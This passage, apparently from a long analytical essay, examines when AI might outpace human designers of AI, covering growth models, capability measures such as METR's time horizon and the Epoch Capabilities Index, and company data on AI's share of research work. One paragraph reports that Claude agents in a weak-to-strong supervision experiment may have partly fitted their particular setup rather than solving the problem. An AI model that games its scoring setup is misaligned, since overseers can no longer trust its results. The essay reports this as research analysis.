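The argument depends more on the AI growth rate than on the human one, which could be 2% or 8% with about the same result. Estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the entire development process. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, less than the yearly doubling needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Growth would still reach that rate if AI progress slowed by a factor of up to about 24.

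The assumption that AI researchers add up in the way the headcount implies is harder to defend. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if enough weaker researchers can always replace a stronger one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly cite a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. They use it to argue that counting copies understates AI effort, because a smarter model may be worth more than a vast number of ordinary ones. That is plausible once models are better than the best researchers. Until then, the same example suggests that the count overstates AI effort, so we can't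 use 25-fold growth in the number of copies to predict when parity will arrive.

Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do only some. As AI labour becomes abundant, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks limit the total. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed:

human effort × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The limit is then about 6 times what people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Tadepalli fitted the model to AI research, but if research as a whole behaved the same way, a 600-fold increase would require AI to do about 92% of all research tasks, including those done in laboratories.

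The missing tasks may include judgement as well as manual work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. AI can therefore produce thousands of correct proofs and still fall short of parity in research as a whole.

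### Whether research effort becomes technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that thinking is only part of research. Labour makes up about 70% of research spending in the United States, and if the other 30% (equipment, materials and so on) stayed fixed, cognitive effort would have to grow about 1.4 times as fast to have the same effect. To be safe, they raise the required increase in cognitive effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds the higher figure by a factor of 1,000.

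They also argue that AI could get much more out of each experiment. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work planning one, reanalyse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already produced more than 200 million predictions. They estimate that experimenters would have needed about 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one year. But experiments still reveal details that matter for drug design and that AlphaFold doesn't provide.

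The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on the equation's assumption that each doubling of effort always multiplies progress by the same amount. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, researchers first do the work they can split up, then increasingly wait for experiments that must run one after another. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase would raise technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, only slightly above the 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this model. Historical data can't settle which model is right, because nobody has observed research effort near ten million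 times its present level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall progress as an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress in medicine. They acknowledge that this is complicated by the fact that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's output. Some economists think of research and production as a chain, in which the steps that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this "weak links" view through work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, and contrasts it with a model of innovation networks by Davidson and colleagues, in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

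Robots could eventually ease the physical limits too. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing so. Their number would double about every two and a half years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but AI research effort, growing 25-fold a year, would double more than ten times in the same period. Even on an optimistic view of robotics, AI could outpace human designers in software well before it did in manufacturing.

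### What counts as a generation

A generation is one pass through a loop in which an AI system helps to build an improved system. The philosopher Toby Ord lists six such loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI could rewrite its harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. It could fine-tune its own weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It could make pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, cheaper, or make it more effective. It could design better chips that existing factories can make, or develop new tools and processes for making chips.

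Ord estimates that one turn of these loops can take seconds for the software around a model (its harness), months for pretraining, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips. An agent that rewrites its own harness a thousand times overnight produces new versions faster than any human team could. But Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside the harness stays the same.

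A comparison of AI and human designers' speed should measure how much each improves the product in the same period, not how many versions each releases. If AI releases a version every week and each is 0.1% better than the last, the product improves by about 5% in a year. A human team that releases one version a year, 20% better than the last, is faster, even though AI has produced 52 times as many generations.

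Long generations cause a different problem, because much of the work on the next one may predate capable AI. Suppose engineers began developing a chip-making machine in 2015 and plan to finish it in 2035. People contribute 10 points of improvement a year throughout, and AI contributes 15 points a year starting in 2027. AI is the faster designer from 2027 on, but by 2035 people will have contributed 200 points and AI only 120. A measure based on finished products would not show the crossover until the machine's successor was finished, perhaps decades later. For a model that takes six months to build, the delay would be only months.

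Whether AI has outpaced human designers can thus depend on which loop is measured. AI may already be ahead in the loop that takes seconds, even though it has barely begun to contribute to the one that takes decades. For AI research, a newly trained model is probably the most useful unit, because it is a big enough step to change what the next round of researchers can do, and new models arrive often enough for observers to notice a change in the rate.

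### Invention and use

Even if AI designs a technology faster than people do, the world may not change as quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster.

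*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, people and companies decide whether to adopt the products, and use gradually spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

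This is a good argument against inferring rapid social change from a crossover, but it doesn't rule out a crossover, because the definition compares rates of design. If AI designs better hospital software every month but hospitals replace theirs every ten years, AI has still outpaced the human designers.

Clinical trials are harder to classify than hospital purchasing. Researchers use trials to find out whether a drug works, and many promising drugs fail, so an untested drug is only a candidate for the next generation. Testing is therefore part of the generation, while a hospital's decision to buy the drug comes after it. As a result, each generation of drugs takes years however quickly AI proposes molecules, whereas a programmer can often test new code within minutes.

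Slow adoption can also hold back design itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost from research that companies have handed over to it. Regulation or habit could keep people doing this research long after AI could replace them. AI would then have reached the crossover point by the side-by-side test, but not by the labour count or the removal test, which depend on how companies use it.

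Sales of one model also help pay for the computers that train its successor. An AI company can avoid some of the delay because its researchers can use a new model to work on the next one before outsiders have access to it. A chip designer, by contrast, has to wait for a factory to make the new chip before running anything on it.

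## Measuring capability, the vertical axis of the curve

To compare how fast people and AI improve a technology, we need a number for how good each version is. Chip makers can run a speed test, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for AI systems, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. Most measure what a system can do, but François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that, on this view, a test score has to be weighed against the data and computing power used to achieve it.

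Arguments about the pace of AI mostly rely on three measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests, METR's time horizon converts test results into human working time, and effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI tests go out of date within a few years. Current models get nearly everything right on tests that were hard in 2023, and many of the models from 2023 have never taken the tests of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes, gets around this by linking tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critique of AI measurement, sets out the equation behind it:

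score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose every slope is 1. Model X scores 88% on an easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on a hard test, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. Model Y has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above. So Y is 2 units more capable than X and 4 units above the easy test's difficulty, and we can predict that it would score about 98% on the easy test.

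According to Lewis, Epoch AI has about 50 tests and 200 models, most of which have scores on only a minority of the tests, and it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. It then rescales the results to a convenient range. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a 30°C day is not 50% hotter than a 20°C day.

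### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The shortest take seconds and the longest take more than a working day. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The version of the equation that Lewis gives can be rearranged as:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^α

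Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and α sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and α is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can handle anything a person does in an hour, or that it works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes.

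Estimated time horizons have risen quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, estimated horizons of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By these estimates, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

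The individual horizons are much less certain than these figures suggest. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and few long ones remained to show where it would fail. The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. In the January set of 228 tasks, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting better data by having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

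In a reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had assigned its stronger people to the harder tasks.

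The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. According to Lewis, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed makes its horizon about 25% shorter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops below 50% sooner.

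### Effective compute

A third approach measures the resources needed to produce a result. Suppose an old training method needs 300 units of computing power to produce a model that reaches a certain test score, and a new method needs only 100. Computational efficiency has tripled. If the developer also doubles the number of computers, its effective compute has grown sixfold, meaning the old method would need six times the original computing power to do the same work.

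Effective compute has grown very fast recently, but estimates of the rate vary widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly growth in computing power for the largest training runs at 4.5-fold and the yearly gain in efficiency at threefold, which multiply to about 13.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collected efficiency estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which would put the total between about 7-fold and 45-fold a year if computing power grew at the same 4.5-fold rate.

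Unlike the ECI, this measure has a true zero, and halving the computing power needed for a result means the same thing at any point on the scale. Several mathematical models of recursive self-improvement use it for this reason. They treat total AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model describes an explosion of labour, with ever more copies of the same researcher, and does not represent researchers becoming more intelligent.

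Efficiency also has to be measured against a fixed result. If a new model can do something the old method couldn't do with any amount of computing power, we have no old figure from which to calculate a ratio. The measure works best for reductions in the computing power needed to reach a known result, and worst for new abilities, which are what people usually have in mind when they talk about a singularity.

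### Ranking and measuring gaps

All three measures are fairly good at ranking AI systems. If one model beats another on most tests, it is probably better at whatever the tests measure. But to say how fast AI is improving, we also need to know how large the gaps between systems are, and Lewis argues that no existing measure provides this. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

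Chess shows how much depends on the scale. Players' Elo ratings are set so that the odds of winning depend on the difference between two ratings:

odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two players' strengths. People often describe computer chess as improving steadily because the best programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but this means their strength has grown roughly exponentially. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 200 points a year on an opponent whose rating never changes, assuming no draws.

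| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's Elo rating rises at a steady rate, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning rises more and more slowly, though every column describes the same games. Ord points out that it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" better describes this progress.

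Chess scores have an obvious link to ability because the point of the game is to win, but other skills lack such a link. A model that beats its rival in 999 of every 1,000 programming contests has winning odds of about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis sees no reason to call it a thousand times better at programming. Even in chess, a computer that never loses to a person is not infinitely better. It wins partly by finding brilliant moves, but mostly by never making a clear mistake.

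The same ambiguity affects measures of AI progress. The next table pairs five models' ECI scores with METR's January estimates of their time horizons.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 | 5.9 |
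| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 320 | 6.5 |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by about 2.4 minutes a month. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it grew by about 29 minutes a month, 12 times as fast. The ECI rose by 0.68 points a month in the earlier period and 0.92 in the later one, only 1.4 times as fast. Growth therefore looks explosive on a chart of the horizon, while the line on a chart of the ECI bends only slightly. Most of this disagreement disappears if we count doublings of the horizon instead of minutes, which makes the later pace about 1.5 times the earlier one. Lewis concludes that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

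### Minutes or doublings

Whether to count minutes or doublings depends partly on what we think a long task shows. Lewis found that each gain of 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. A model that went from 50% to 56% and then to 62% would therefore show steady growth on a chart of tasks completed and exponential growth on a chart of its horizon in minutes.

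Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the length of tasks an AI can do has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly might take an outsider weeks with the textbooks, but we wouldn't take the ratio of those times as the ratio of their mathematical abilities. If human times work like this, a steady gain in AI ability will always show up as exponential growth in task length.

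If capability were proportional to the horizon, the results would be hard to believe, even though an employer who hands over a two-day task saves twice as much as with a one-day task. On the estimates Lewis used, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The 426-minute step between these two consecutive versions would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

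Counting doublings avoids this result but doesn't produce an even scale either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would appear to speed up in the easier range, which lies between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table.

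The ECI's units also come from an assumption. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve by convention, and Lewis notes that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well while spacing the models differently. The equation also assumes that every test's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If that is wrong, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Swapping one reasonable curve for another has little effect on the overall picture. The effect could be much larger if the tests have changed, since test designers choose tasks that current models can almost do. Lewis raises this as a possible explanation for the faster ECI growth that Epoch AI reports after April 2024.

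### What taking a logarithm changes

People can reasonably disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm. Ord argues that this choice can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity.

To see why, suppose a score starts at 2 and is squared every year. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of times we have to double 1 to reach the score.

| Year | Score | Logarithm | Logarithm of the logarithm |
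|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

The score grows faster than any exponential. Its logarithm doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the base-2 logarithm of that logarithm rises linearly, by 1 a year. Faster-than-exponential growth in a measure of AI therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on AI itself.

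No such trick works on a finite-time singularity, where a curve passes every finite level before a fixed date. The logarithm passes 1,000 when the score passes 2^1000, which happens before the date if the score passes every level by then. The same is true for any other level of the logarithm, so it also passes every level before the date. Likewise, if the logarithm passes every level before the date, so does the score. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. We can ask whether a curve has a singularity without first settling which of several similar measures is natural.

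### When reaching infinity means little

Two measures of the same system can produce differently shaped curves. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system answers one question a minute, and its error rate falls from 4% to zero over four years. Its mean time between failures starts at 25 minutes and grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

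| Year | Answers correct | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 97% | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 98% | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 99% | 100 minutes |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The time between errors has a finite-time singularity in year four: it goes to infinity, and so does its logarithm. But the share of correct answers rises by one point a year and stops at 100%, which is not paradoxical. Pocket calculators have been at that point for decades on simple addition.

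Ord borrows a distinction from physics to explain this case. When Karl Schwarzschild published his mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, some of the quantities in it became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates he had used to label points in space and time, which they call a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates, so it is an essential singularity. The infinite time between errors is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when we measure reliability as a percentage.

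METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. In the equation for the odds of success, an infinite h means the model succeeds every time, however long the task. An AI system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not be unlimited intelligence. Ord points out that the system might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas. Another AI system might also solve far harder problems, or the same ones with much less computing power. The bare equation behind the ECI has the same property, since σ reaches 100% only when capability is infinite. A model with perfect scores on every test would therefore have no finite capability, and the sensible response would be to write harder tests.

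Effective compute may be another case, since it could in principle grow without limit while other abilities level off. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI excel in fields where there is no clear way to score results, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Work without an answer key

Those fields are the largest gap in the existing measures. Tests are easier to run when a computer can mark them, so the ECI and the time horizon rely mostly on tests of that kind. Developers can also train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that its results may be limited because the measures that showed faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

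METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings rank models in a few broad steps, so they can't show whether judgement is improving faster or slower than coding.

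Real jobs mix checkable work with judgement, and models with high scores have not always succeeded at them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The ECI may still rank models correctly, but a model can lead it without being able to replace the people who built it.

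The time horizon is also limited because the people METR times are usually unfamiliar with the task. Lewis notes that on maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders. A model with a ten-hour horizon might therefore be doing what an experienced employee does in an hour.

### Which measure suits a claim about designers

The lack of an even scale matters less for identifying the crossover than for claims about acceleration. Suppose people and AI each start with a chip that scores 100 and work on it separately for a year. The people's chip ends up at 110 and the AI's at 104. The people have improved the chip more on any scale that keeps the chips in the same order. The side-by-side test therefore needs only a ranking, provided that both sides start from the same version and have the same amount of time.

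The removal test asks whether AI more than doubles the rate of progress, which we can measure in time instead of points. If people and AI together reach some level of capability in a year, and people alone would have taken more than two years, then AI has outpaced human designers, whatever units the level is in. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier already works this way. Whether progress is speeding up, however, can depend on the scale used to measure capability.

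For AI research, the best vertical axis is probably the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard, as long as both old and new methods can meet that standard. Ratios between its values are meaningful, and researchers actually try to lower it. The ECI covers more abilities and is better for comparing models across several years, when no single standard remains useful. Neither measure shows whether people or AI designed the improvements.

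The time horizon comes closer to measuring a model's ability to design AI, since many of METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI researcher. But it is a poor measure of how fast a model can design, because it is based on how long the tasks take humans. A model with a 12-hour horizon might need ten minutes or a week to do 12 hours of human work.

A more direct approach is to give AI a piece of research and measure the improvement. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, relying mainly on the model's performance in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. In this kind of speedrun, the contestant modifies the program that trains a small language model so that the model reaches a fixed quality as quickly as possible. The result is a time, and people and AI can start from the same program, so the speedrun is close to a small side-by-side test of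 the two.

AI may already be the faster designer on tasks like these, but someone else has chosen the goal, written the scoring rule and picked a program small enough to retrain many times. A researcher at a leading company also has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment that could tie up thousands of chips. METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

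## Measuring how much of the design work AI does

AI can do most of the work in AI research, measured in hours, long before it can do the research by itself. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their own research work AI was doing. By some of these figures, AI was doing more of the work than people by the summer, but by others it was still far short of that.

### Hours, lines of code and tasks

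OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours the company's coding agents ran with the hours its research staff worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about 76% of the combined hours. The staff counted include managers and people who build infrastructure, and the count misses some agent use.

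Spending on agents rose just as abruptly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI's chart shows the median close to zero in February and at about $150 in June, then climbing steeply from late July. The day OpenAI published the chart, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). If he was right, that model caused most of the rise.

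Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that staff merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the remaining lines. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

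Neither hours nor lines show whether people or AI directed the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tries to address this by measuring how much AI research AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in them on a scale by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to AI leading the work and finally doing it with no people involved. AI counts as leading a task if it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people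 only supervise.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by this standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August. In February it had led less than 1%. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but did none of it entirely alone.

The share of tasks that AI leads can jump even when its contribution grows gradually, because a task counts only once that contribution reaches a threshold. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months may therefore exaggerate how quickly AI's contribution grew. Suppose graders say AI leads a task once it does 80% of the work. If AI did 60% of the work on every task in February and 85% in August, the share of tasks it leads would go from zero to 100%, although its contribution grew by less than half.

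| What is counted | Where and when | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code | Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Hours, interactive agents and employees | Anthropic, August 2026 | 86% |
| Hours, agents and research staff | OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 76% |
| AI research that AI leads | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| AI research that AI does alone | Anthropic, August 2026 | 0% |

The two companies' hours are not comparable because they cover different staff and different kinds of agent, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. But the 86% and the 26% both come from one company in the same month, so a difference in how much the companies use AI can't explain the gap between the two figures. Agents at that company do most of the hours, while people still do more than supervise on about three quarters of the work.

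### What people still decide

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Most of their output in January was research and infrastructure code, and they have since taken on much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

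The agents also needed help with longer jobs. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended problems in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its definition of success is stricter in one respect, because a session counts only if the user didn't need to correct Claude. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and the engineer had already chosen the problem.

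A measure based on labour hours can show AI outpacing human designers while people still decide what gets built. Suppose a researcher spends an hour choosing between two training methods, and agents then spend 99 hours testing the chosen one. AI has done 99% of the work by hours. If the researcher chose the wrong method, those 99 hours may contribute nothing, and a better choice would have helped more than doubling the number of agents.

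Human work also becomes scarcer relative to everything else as AI takes over other tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic has already hit one such bottleneck, because its agents write code faster than people can review it. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

Reading is a similar constraint. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If output doubled again, reading it all would leave no time for anything else. Employees have built tools that show what the agents are doing, so they can check the work without reading it. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. A smaller share of new technical hires are junior.

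Anthropic responds to the worry about judgement by arguing that brilliant ideas play a small part in AI research. Years pass between inventions on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in the meantime researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If AI does that part and people choose the directions, each person can steer far more research. This is a good argument that AI speeds up research, but it doesn't show that AI is the faster designer by the side-by-side test, where AI has to choose its own experiments.

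Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which the side-by-side test allows. But the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models, so they may have partly learned to do well in that particular setup.

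A more direct test of judgement had a less impressive result. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the judge would prefer the AI's choices overall only if researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of such moments.

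### From work to uplift

To apply the removal test, we need to know how much AI's work contributes, starting with how much more productive it makes each researcher. If AI writes 80% of the code, each engineer is five times as productive only if the engineers would have written all the same code without AI and do nothing except write code.

In an earlier survey at Anthropic, employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as convenient tools and exploratory projects. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive. A reader on Redwood Research's blog quoted the argument that AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code".

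The most careful way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 open-source developers and decided at random which of their programming tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. They used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little experience with AI, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The 40-point error in the developers' estimates is more relevant today, because most later evidence on uplift comes from asking people.

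METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but according to Kwa, AI had by then become so useful that METR could not measure the uplift this way, because developers preferred to work with AI. A trial needs people to do some of their tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks where AI would help most, the trial will underestimate how useful AI is. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive, since the tasks worth testing take people longer and longer to do without AI.

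METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked questions such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

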